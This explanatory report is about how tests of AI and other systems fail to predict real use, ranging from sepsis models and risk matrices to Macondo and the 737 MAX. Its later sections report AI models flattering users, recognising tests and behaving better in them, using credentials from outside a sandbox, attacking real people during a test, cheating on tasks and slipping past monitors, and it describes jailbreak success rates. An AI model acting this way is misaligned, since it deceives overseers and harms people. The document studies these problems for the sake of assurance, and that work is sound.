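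In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap between Epic's accuracy figure and theirs. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. Its figure is evidence that the model agrees with clinicians, but a hospital buys such a model to find the patients clinicians have missed.

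Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how the sepsis model's score changed with the timing of the predictions they counted. Across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, the model scored 0.87 when they counted every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they also left out predictions made after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, it scored 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. The model took antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its apparent skill probably came from the doctors' own suspicions. Some of the drop may also reflect how little data a patient's record holds so early in a stay.

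Epic disputed the Michigan findings, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. It added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The point about thresholds has some merit, since a higher one would have produced fewer false alarms. But a higher threshold would also have missed more cases, the researchers' threshold was within Epic's recommended range, and the AUROC doesn't depend on the choice because it covers every threshold. The model also flagged about 38 stays for each of the 183 patients.

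Results also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled the external evaluations of the original model in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* and got 0.65. Results at nine hospitals in one network ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so a tenth hospital could not have predicted its own result from Epic's figure or Michigan's. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the researchers who studied that network suggested that such models may be most useful where patients are less severely ill.

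Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, before the Michigan paper appeared, and released it in August 2022. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it had also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can tune this version on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems and found AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic's own checks had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures held up. The new version also beat the old one at every site.

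The alert thresholds did not transfer as well. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needs a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needs 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss more than 40% of its cases. At the 60% setting, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The analysis also left out 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available, when Epic considers the scores unreliable.

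### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. OpenAI said it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI had tested the GPT-4o update fairly thoroughly. Interconnects, a newsletter by an AI researcher, lists the kinds of check that OpenAI described: benchmarks of ability, hands-on trials by experts, safety tests in high-risk areas, and A/B tests, which give a small share of real users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's. The offline evaluations, meaning those without live users, generally looked good, and the people in the A/B tests seemed to like the model. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers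 didn't explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

*OpenAI's Latest Tech Report*, a summary of the company's explanation, describes the decision to go ahead with the release. Testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt somewhat off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The team therefore had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favourable A/B results, and chose to rely on the A/B results.

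The A/B test matched real use better than almost any other test could, because the people, their questions and the version of the model were all real. But it measured whether people liked the answers soon after reading them, and a larger test would only have measured that more precisely. OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI later added that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

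The testers' side of the argument was harder to act on before the release than it seems in hindsight. Interconnects points out that odd-seeming models are common in development, and that relying on qualitative judgements about them feels risky. A company can't cancel a release every time an expert has vague misgivings. It can design a test for whatever is bothering the expert, but the release schedule may not allow time for this.

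### What a benchmark score measures

A test has measurement validity if it measures what people take it to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues apply this idea to attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to get harmful output from a model succeed. Researchers use these rates to rank models by safety, but some count one attempt per harmful request, while others let the attacker try many times and keep the best result.

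A test that sends each harmful request once can greatly understate how often an attacker who retries will succeed. Suppose such a test uses 100 requests, and the model complies with 5% of them on average. If it always complies with the same five and never with the rest, an attacker who tries each request 50 times still succeeds with only five. If instead it has a 5% chance of complying with any request on each try, that attacker succeeds with about 92. When Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's output is), the average success rate on a single try stayed mostly flat until the highest settings, but the variation in success rates between prompts changed a great deal.

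Most studies of jailbreaking, which means getting a model to bypass its own restrictions, equate safety with refusing harmful requests. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers increasingly question this. As an absurd comparison, they define unsafe output as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a definition that is precise but has nothing to do with safety. Refusal is a much better proxy than that, but a model that refuses can still do harm. It might refuse an openly dangerous request, then answer the same request when somebody splits it into innocent-looking questions. Refusing can also be harmful in itself. A discharge tool that refused to write letters for complicated patients would make no dosing errors in them, but the patients' family doctors would receive no letters.

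Checks on the validity of benchmarks can themselves go wrong. One such check edits the questions to see whether a model's score responds as it should. Rewording a question should not change the score, but on many benchmarks reversing its meaning should. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, ran such checks on five safety benchmarks with two models and recorded the faults in their own software. On two benchmarks, one kind of edit never reached the program that scored the answers, so it could not have changed the scores, whatever the model did. On another run, the software could read only 44% of a model's answers and counted the rest as wrong. The team also introduced one bug while fixing another. The final figures alone would not have revealed any of these faults. This is one team's experience with its own code, so it doesn't establish how common such faults are.

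### Agents that change between test and use

An AI system may soon differ from the version that testers examined. This is a particular problem with agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can use tools and keep a memory. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, which is meant to use agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing. To examine what such a promise could deliver, Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that testers can put bounds on what the system might do, that it behaves repeatably, and that its objectives stay stable. They concluded that agents weaken all eight.

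An agent with memory can change from one week to the next without anyone updating it. It may also choose its own sources and tools while it runs, or acquire sub-agents after certification. Each output becomes the input to the next step, so small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 61% of the time, assuming errors are independent and any one error spoils the result. When agents delegate work to each other, events move faster, which leaves the human supervisor less time to step in.

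This can lead to the case that most worried Richard and colleagues, in which an organisation only looks assured. The claims may be sensible and the test results accurate, but the results describe a system that has since changed. The researchers think testers can still support narrower claims if their methods mature. One example is a claim about an agent that works within a bounded mission, under limits that software enforces as it runs, and with a known amount of variation between runs. Where evidence runs out, they want it to carry an expiry condition and the remaining uncertainty to have a named owner. They left the large question of whether a human operator can really supervise such a system to later work.

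### Moving the test closer to the use

In each of these cases, further testing or actual use exposed the problem. Developers and buyers can remove much of the difference between test conditions and conditions of use by testing with real users, at real sites, or in stages, but each method has drawbacks.

Randomised studies can be cheap. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in all, though the study also took the time of seven doctors and the research team. The delay was a bigger drawback. They finished collecting data in October 2024, but the paper appeared in February 2026, when the models they had tested were well out of date. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists other problems: the developer may update the model during the study, people in the control group may use AI without permission, and the participants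 may be unlike the eventual users. It recommends fixing the model version and treating a single study as evidence about one configuration. A buyer of the next version therefore has to argue that the change doesn't matter or run the study again.

Field validation uses real patients and the real system, but it often comes after the decision it should inform. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using Epic's second sepsis model, and the first large study across several health systems came out six months later. That study could not show whether the alerts saved lives. Its definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, which an alert might prompt a doctor to order, so the alerts could have affected which patients counted as having sepsis. The researchers were somewhat reassured that sepsis rates stayed at their historical level. A field trial can also find benefits that accuracy figures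 miss. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic's nursing director said that the model helped MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, give antibiotics to emergency patients with sepsis almost an hour faster. She was speaking for the vendor, but time to treatment is much closer to what a hospital wants to know than an AUROC.

In a staged release, as with aircraft types that enter service a few at a time, the first users carry more of the risk. The method also depends on measuring the right thing at each stage, and the GPT-4o update passed through such a stage. OpenAI could reverse the update quickly, which limited the damage among the 500 million people it said were using ChatGPT each week. A hospital, by contrast, can't recall a letter once a family doctor has acted on it.

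The medical director could combine these methods. For a month the tool could draft letters in the background while doctors wrote their own, and reviewers could read 500 of the drafts. The reviewing would take about 83 hours, and the test would use the same inputs and version as real use without putting any patient at risk. To measure how many errors clinicians catch, a pharmacist could plant one serious error in each of 100 drafts and intercept every letter before it went out. If the clinicians caught 90, the director could be 95% confident that they catch between about 83% and 94% of errors like those, under those conditions. Clinicians who know about the exercise will probably read more carefully than they would at the end of a night shift, so she should assume that they catch fewer errors in normal use.

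After that, one ward could use the tool for real while the pharmacist checked every signed letter. This test would match the claim most closely, but a ward that sends 200 letters a month would need more than 12 years to produce the 29,956 clean letters required to support the claim of one serious error in 10,000.

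## Properties that behavioural tests cannot confirm

Enough letters would settle the claim about discharge letters, even if collecting them took a twelve-year pilot. Suppose the supplier also tells the hospital that its model has no hidden aim, meaning that it never pursues a goal of its own while appearing to do the job. More letters may not help at all with this claim, because a model that had such an aim, and behaved well whenever it judged that it was being tested, would leave the same record as a model that never had one.

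Each error-free letter is evidence against a 1% error rate, because a bad tool errs more or less at random. But if a model with a hidden aim would pass every test, a clean result is equally probable whether or not the aim exists, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many prompts are tested.

That is the worst case, and a model might instead hide its aim badly or fail to recognise some tests. A clean record would then be some evidence that the model does not have the aim. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the tests would catch a model that had it.

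### What laws presume and what outsiders can check

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that AI laws and guidelines increasingly depend on claims that behavioural tests cannot verify. It calls a safety claim fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence does not support the conclusion drawn from it. A fragile claim may still be true. If a supplier's only evidence that its system has no hidden aim is its own test results, the claim is fragile for both reasons.

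They then compared 21 governance instruments, mostly laws and voluntary codes, with what outside evaluators can do. They judged how much access to a model an evaluator would need to produce the evidence each instrument accepts, on a scale from seeing only the model's outputs, through reading the developer's documents, to inspecting the model's internal workings and training data. When this exceeds the access that evaluators routinely get, they call the difference an audit gap. They rated 16 instruments amber, meaning that negotiated access could at least partly close the gap, and three red, meaning that independent checkers do not have the necessary access at any scale. Only Singapore's testing framework, AI Verify, was partly green, because tests can show much of what it covers.

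The researchers acknowledge that these ratings are their own judgement, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text. The ratings also depend on how they interpret each law. They gave California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act the same access code, but rated the first red and the second amber. SB 53 requires developers to report publicly on catastrophic risk, which Seth and Sankarapu take to presuppose that somebody can rule out hidden objectives. A legislator might answer that the law only requires disclosure. The researchers concede that regulators may have chosen accountable processes because nobody could verify the outcome. Their comparison is therefore better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what lawmakers believed.

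They also accept that behavioural tests, which look only at what a model does, are often adequate for bounded properties such as bias or robustness to specified inputs, and can show that a capability is present. The hospital could test whether the tool favours one company's medicines by giving it matched patient records and comparing the letters, but this would not show whether the tool favours them only when nobody is checking.

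Some defenders of testing reply that probabilistic bounds from tests, used within a safety case, are enough for aviation and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers know comparatively well how those products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions they meet. The conditions that frontier AI meets are not yet limited in this way.

### How far a clean check lowers the odds

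Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a new model is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The model passes a pre-release check that detects half of misaligned models. Of 1,000 models with the same 5% chance, 50 would be misaligned, and 25 of those would pass along with the 950 sound ones. The probability that this model is misaligned is therefore 25 in 975, or about 2.6%. If the check detected 95% of misaligned models, only 2.5 of the 50 would pass on average, and the probability would fall to about 0.3%.

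| Share of misaligned models that the check detects | Starting from 1% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 11% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

The table assumes that sound models always pass. If the check wrongly flagged one sound model in ten, the two results for a 5% starting figure would still be about 2.8% and 0.3%, so false alarms matter little here. The starting figure matters a lot, and it is mostly opinion. Two people who start at 1% and 20% will still disagree about twentyfold after the model passes a check that detects half of unsound models.

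Several weak checks can do better than one strong one if they miss different models. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If it passes five independent checks that each detect half of misaligned models, that chance falls to 0.16%. But if all five checks miss the same models, it falls only to 2.6%, and adding more checks of that kind does not lower it further. This could happen if half of all misaligned models recognised every test and behaved well in it. Even a check that caught all the others would then leave a 2.6% chance.

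### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic chose not to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios, such as those in which a model could commit blackmail. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had often identified the scenarios as tests in its output, and the company said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025).

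A model can also recognise a test without saying so. In June 2026 Anthropic described evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized". To find the unspoken cases, the company gives an investigator tools for reading a model's internal state and has it review transcripts of its behavioural audits. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of transcripts reached that score for Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. According to cheema, Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how much this awareness changes what the model does, or in which direction. The criticism is fair, because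 anyone relying on the other test results needs to know the effect.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Its outputs also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. Test awareness probably doesn't explain the whole improvement, since Opus 5.5 had a sandbox rate of 3.3% with almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1. This comparison is rough because the awareness scores came from different tests.

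A small experiment suggests that awareness of being tested explains some good behaviour in tests, at least on some tasks. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut the cheating rate of Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Across a set of such tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. It still cheated on a programming task that was not designed as a trap, and peralice's impression was that it exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

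Other developers' models also tend to recognise tests. OpenAI says that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). The newsletter thezvi reviewed Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon and found that evaluation awareness was much higher than before, with mixed evidence on its effects. The post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Meta's Muse Spark remarked on being tested at the highest rate Apollo had seen. It also reports that a reviewer answered "Uncertain" to the claim that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cannot hide misaligned goals, partly because artificial traps reveal less when a model can recognise them.

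In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published its own measurements. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concluded that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. For example, models used to need to write down their reasoning, which overseers could read. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas earlier models could manage only problems that would take up to six minutes. Models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether anyone was monitoring them.

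When a model suspects it is being tested (evaluation awareness), its good behaviour should be discounted more than its bad behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in AISI's testing in which the model attempted a cyberattack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In re-creations of the incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model appears to think that nothing is real.

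### Ways to learn more

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. AISI built a tool that imitates the setting in which a developer's staff use a model. When researchers ran real tasks through it, models couldn't reliably tell the result from records of actual use. They could still recognise safety-relevant scenarios to some extent, and those scenarios matter most for detecting hidden aims. AISI found no research sabotage by three Anthropic models from 2025 and called this encouraging initial evidence with important limitations.

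Researchers can also look inside the model with a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict from the model's internal activity whether a concept such as deception is present. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. Those are strong results on a test set, but where deception is rare, most alarms would be false. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones would raise over 100 false alarms for each deceptive response it caught.

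Inspecting a model's internals has revealed things that its outputs concealed. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes an early version of Mythos Preview whose actions looked harmless while its internal activity pointed to concealment. Anthropic said it was "fairly confident" that such behaviour came from attempts to finish the user's task by unwanted means, not from an unrelated hidden goal. The absence of a hidden goal is still unconfirmed, though the claim has better support than outputs alone could give.

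Seth and Sankarapu think the best objection to their own proposal is that methods for examining a model's internals could be fragile too. A probe may reliably detect something other than the property that matters, and a developer could train a model to pass the probe. They therefore want three kinds of internal evidence to agree: a probe, an experiment that alters parts of the model to find which ones cause the behaviour, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. They expect the first two to be feasible today, under secure conditions, on models with up to about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but not yet on the largest models. If their proposed trials fail, they want governments to demand narrower claims.

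Researchers can estimate how often auditors catch hidden faults by planting some themselves. They train some models to have a hidden aim, mix them with sound ones, and count how many the auditors find. In one such exercise, which Seth and Sankarapu describe, teams with tools for examining a model's internals did markedly better at uncovering a hidden objective than a team without access to the model's data. In 2025 AISI used a similar exercise to compare ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in a test.

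Such studies need many planted models, because each model is a single trial. By the same reasoning as for the clean letters, auditors who found the aim in 20 models out of 20 could be 95% confident only that they detect at least 86% of such aims. If the probability that a model had such an aim was 5% before the audit, finding nothing would then leave it at up to 0.7%. To support a detection rate of 95%, the auditors would need to find the aim in 59 models without a miss. Even then, someone has to argue that aims planted by researchers are about as hard to find as aims that arise by accident in training, and that argument is the weakest part of the method.

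A developer can also combine methods. In an essay on its alignment blog, Anthropic proposed many largely independent lines of defence, including audits of internals, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and monitoring soon after release. Much of the proposal's strength depends on that independence, as the five weak checks showed. Monitoring after release at least covers real use. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of internal use had found no long-term strategic deception. It nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain.

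The remaining option is to rely on safeguards outside the model. The claim that the model has no hidden aim is then replaced by one that is easier to check, that the model cannot cause more than a certain amount of harm here, whatever its aims. Seth and Sankarapu object that this does not satisfy a law with requirements for the model itself, but a buyer usually cares more about harm than about aims. If the letter tool can't send anything, a separate program checks every dose and a clinician signs, the hospital can support its claim about dose errors without settling whether the model has a hidden aim. An agent with access to a company's computers is harder to contain, and its containment may depend partly on another AI system that monitors it. In tests described by 凤凰网, recent models got past a monitor more often than earlier models did when the monitor saw only their actions.

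## What a risk register records and what it leaves out

The hospital can guard against a danger from its letter tool only if somebody has thought of it. Staff write such dangers down in the risk register. Engineers keep a similar list, the hazard log, of conditions that can lead to harm, such as a draft with a wrong dose.

### From a worry to a score

Staff often fill in a register at a meeting. Someone describes a risk, and the group scores how likely it is and how severe the harm would be, commonly from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 5. They multiply the two numbers, name an owner and record a measure that should reduce the risk. Then they score it again as if the measure were working, which gives what risk managers call the residual risk. Two of the hospital's entries might look like this:

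| | Wrong dose in a letter | Tool out of service |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood × severity | 2 × 3 = 6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Owner | Chief pharmacist | Head of IT |
| Measure | A clinician reads and signs every letter | Doctors write letters themselves from a template |
| Likelihood × severity after the measure | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 |

These entries are useful because the chief pharmacist now knows she is responsible for dealing with wrong doses, and the wards have a plan for when the tool fails. But the two risks have the same score as each other, both before and after the measures, although a wrong dose can kill a patient and a tool failure mostly makes doctors work late.

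The pharmacist's group cut the likelihood score for a wrong dose from 2 to 1 because they expected clinicians to catch most wrong doses. They did not record this reason, and nobody had measured how many wrong doses clinicians catch. Pickering writes in *Risk matrices* that organisations use this kind of rescoring to demonstrate that a control is effective. It can't demonstrate that, because the people who chose the control also chose the new score.

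Even the word "likelihood" is unclear. If one letter in 10,000 has a serious error, an error is very unlikely in any one letter, but in a hospital that sends 50,000 letters a year, about five letters a year will have one. One member of the group could reasonably score the likelihood as 1 and another as 3, even if they agree on the facts.

### What happens to the ranking

Risk managers often plot the scores on a coloured grid called a risk matrix, with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox published a mathematical critique of these grids, and much of the later criticism draws on it.

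The scores in a risk register can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose likelihood and severity are each measured from 0 to 1, each scale is split into three bands at one third and two thirds, and a risk's score is the product of its two band numbers. Risk A has a likelihood of 0.34 and a severity of 0.34, so both fall just inside the middle band and it scores 2 × 2 = 4. Risk B has a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 0.99, so it scores 1 × 3 = 3. A manager who works down the list will deal with A first. But the expected loss, which is likelihood times severity, is about 0.116 for A and 0.317 for B, so B's is about 2.7 times as large. If people dread disasters more than expected loss reflects, that is a reason to rank B higher still.

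The example uses numbers close to the edges of the bands. If risks were spread evenly over the grid, a risk from B's square would have a larger expected loss than one from A's square about one time in six, so the matrix would usually rank the two correctly.

Real risks tend not to spread evenly, though. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's argument, notes that many organisations face a mix of frequent small losses and rare large ones. Suppose the likelihood and severity of every risk on the list add up to 0.6. A risk at 0.3 and 0.3 scores 1 and has an expected loss of 0.09, while a risk at 0.5 and 0.1 scores 2 and has an expected loss of 0.05. On that list, every risk that scores 2 is smaller than every risk that scores 1, so a manager would do better choosing at random than by score. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) retells Cox's example of fuel leaks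 scored with an American military standard, in which the ranking is also wrong.

Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many of the other pairs are like the hospital's two entries, which have the same score but very different risks. An organisation can reduce these faults by recording estimates such as "between one and ten wrong doses a year" instead of points, though the estimates may be poor.

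### Who does the scoring

People also disagree about what the points mean. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) describes work by Budescu, Broomell and Po, who found that people understand verbal descriptions very differently even when they have specific guidelines. It also reports an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of responses on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. If people scored likelihood and severity independently and in that pattern, more than half the entries in a register would score 9, 12 or 16, and one person changing a score by one point could move an entry past much of the list.

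Published examples have the same faults. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a review of 30 oil-industry papers that recommended and demonstrated a risk matrix, chosen from 527 that mentioned risk matrices. The reviewers looked for known defects, such as inconsistent decisions about which risks to accept and scorers' preference for the middle of the scale.

Talbot (2018), a practitioner who defends matrices, thinks the discussion they prompt is sometimes more useful than the rating. Matrices also keep a workshop on track and direct managers' attention to the highest priorities. Cox concluded that people should use matrices with caution and carefully explain the judgements embedded in them, and Talbot agrees. The hospital's register would be much better if the pharmacist had written "assumes that clinicians catch nine wrong doses in ten" next to her score of 1.

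### What a list cannot show

Better scores would not help with a hazard that nobody listed. A register may have 20 entries because the tool has 20 risks or because the team ran out of time. Staff can search more systematically by following a letter from the ward notes to the family doctor and asking at each step what would happen if the information were missing, late, duplicated or about another patient. This finds more hazards, but it can't prove that none remain.

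A risk register also lists risks separately even when they are connected. Suppose one entry says that 1% of drafted letters contain an error, and another says that clinicians miss one error in ten when checking ordinary letters. Across 50,000 letters a year, those rates imply 50 missed errors. But if the tool makes its mistakes mainly in long letters for patients on fourteen medicines, and clinicians miss half the errors in those letters, the number is about 250. Both entries can be accurate while the register leaves out that the errors occur mainly where clinicians are more likely to miss them.

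The director also needs to know the total risk. If each of the 20 entries had a 0.5% chance of killing a patient in a year, and they were independent, the chance of at least one death would be about 9.5%, but no row in the register contains that figure. Splitting entries hides more of the risk. If the pharmacist replaces "wrong dose" with separate entries for insulin, blood thinners and three other groups of drugs, each will look less likely than the original, and the scores will fall although nothing on the wards has changed.

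### The Macondo register

On the evening of 20 April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig was finishing work on Macondo, BP's exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico, when oil and gas surged up the well and exploded. Eleven men died, and almost five million barrels of oil flowed into the sea over the next 87 days.

According to *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by BOEMRE, the US agency that then regulated offshore drilling, a BP standard of January 2009 required every facility to keep a risk register and an action plan. The standard also instructed BP's businesses to look for places where workers had grown used to a risk. The Macondo engineers kept their register in a spreadsheet and identified 23 risks. They could file each one under any of eight headings, including health and safety, environmental, and reputation, but they used only cost, production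 and schedule.

One of the 23 risks in BP's register for the Macondo well was a well-control problem, meaning a failure to keep oil and gas from forcing their way into the well. The engineers classed it as a cost risk. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) reports that the team rated the impact "medium", or $1–3 million, after comparing it with events they had experienced themselves. The Board concluded that they had pictured losing a stretch of the well, presumably to stuck pipe or escaping drilling fluid, and not a blowout. Both of those problems happened at Macondo before the disaster, so the entry forecast them quite well. But BP required further reduction of a risk that size only "where cost beneficial", so the team accepted it and planned nothing more.

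In January 2010, BP identified blowouts as one of the two highest major-accident risks in its Gulf drilling business. According to a draft plan from the same month, risk registers in that business often left out major hazards, and it was difficult to add risks together. Neither finding changed the register entry for this well.

The engineers did no analysis with the register after 20 June 2009, ten months before the blowout. John Guide, a BP manager, testified that they used a register throughout the drilling, but BOEMRE's investigators concluded that it was used only in the design phase. Much of the relevant information came later. For instance, the well lost more than 3,000 barrels of drilling mud, which suggested that cementing it might be difficult. The investigators listed eight continuing risks of this sort that BP's drilling engineers had neither evaluated nor communicated.

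They also listed seven late decisions that saved BP money and rig time, and judged that at least five increased the risk. In one, BP used six centralisers instead of 21. These devices hold the steel pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can surround it. An engineer wrote in an email about this decision, "Who cares, it's done, end of story, we'll probably be fine." The investigators found no evidence that anybody had put these decisions through the register or BP's other formal risk processes.

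A cement barrier failed, and the crew misread a pressure test that should have revealed the failure. Listing a blowout in the register might not have prevented either, so it would be too much to say that the spreadsheet caused the accident. The investigators also found no explicit statement that BP had knowingly traded safety for money. But the entry as written gave nobody a reason to ask whether the barriers against a blowout were good enough, and the Chemical Safety Board found no documents showing that BP had analysed whether they were.

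### The 737 MAX hazard assessment

Aircraft makers work much more carefully. They list the ways each function could fail and classify each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The category determines how rare the failure must be and how much analysis and backup equipment the design needs, so a wrong category can also reduce the checking that might reveal the mistake.

The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up at steep angles. Boeing added a software function, MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to lower the nose when a sensor measured too steep an angle to the airflow. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US transport accident investigator, the NTSB, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category for failures that would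 be rare and might reduce control or add to the crew's workload.

Boeing based this rating on the assumption that pilots would readily recognise the problem, correct it without exceptional skill, act at once, and follow the procedures they had memorised. It tested the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser directly, so the pilots felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the sensor failure, which on the accident flights also shook the captain's control column and set off airspeed and altitude warnings.

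The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's majority staff published in 2020, describes Boeing's own simulator tests from 2012. One pilot, helped by good teamwork, dealt with the fault in about four seconds. Another took more than ten and found the condition "catastrophic". An engineer asked whether Boeing should put the fault in that category, since some pilots might not recognise it in time. The finding appeared in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no sign that anyone had told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The tests involved an increasingly tight turn outside the normal flying conditions that the "major" rating covered, so they did not directly refute that rating. However, they showed that a professional test pilot could need more than twice the time that Boeing assumed.

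MCAS could originally move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees, but in March 2016 Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and allowed the function to operate at lower speeds. Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing then reassessed the hazards. According to the NTSB, pilots reassessed them in a simulator and left the category unchanged. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* says that Boeing failed to rerun its safety assessments on the new logic. AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees at low speed, or repeated activations, in the simulator. In any case, the limit in the original safety assessment document no longer matched the aeroplane.

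Because of the rating, Boeing did not have to give MCAS a backup for its sensor. The aircraft had two sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. In December 2015 an engineer asked in an email whether the design was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 a group of engineers and pilots considered whether a faulty sensor could make MCAS activate repeatedly, and decided it did not need a redesign.

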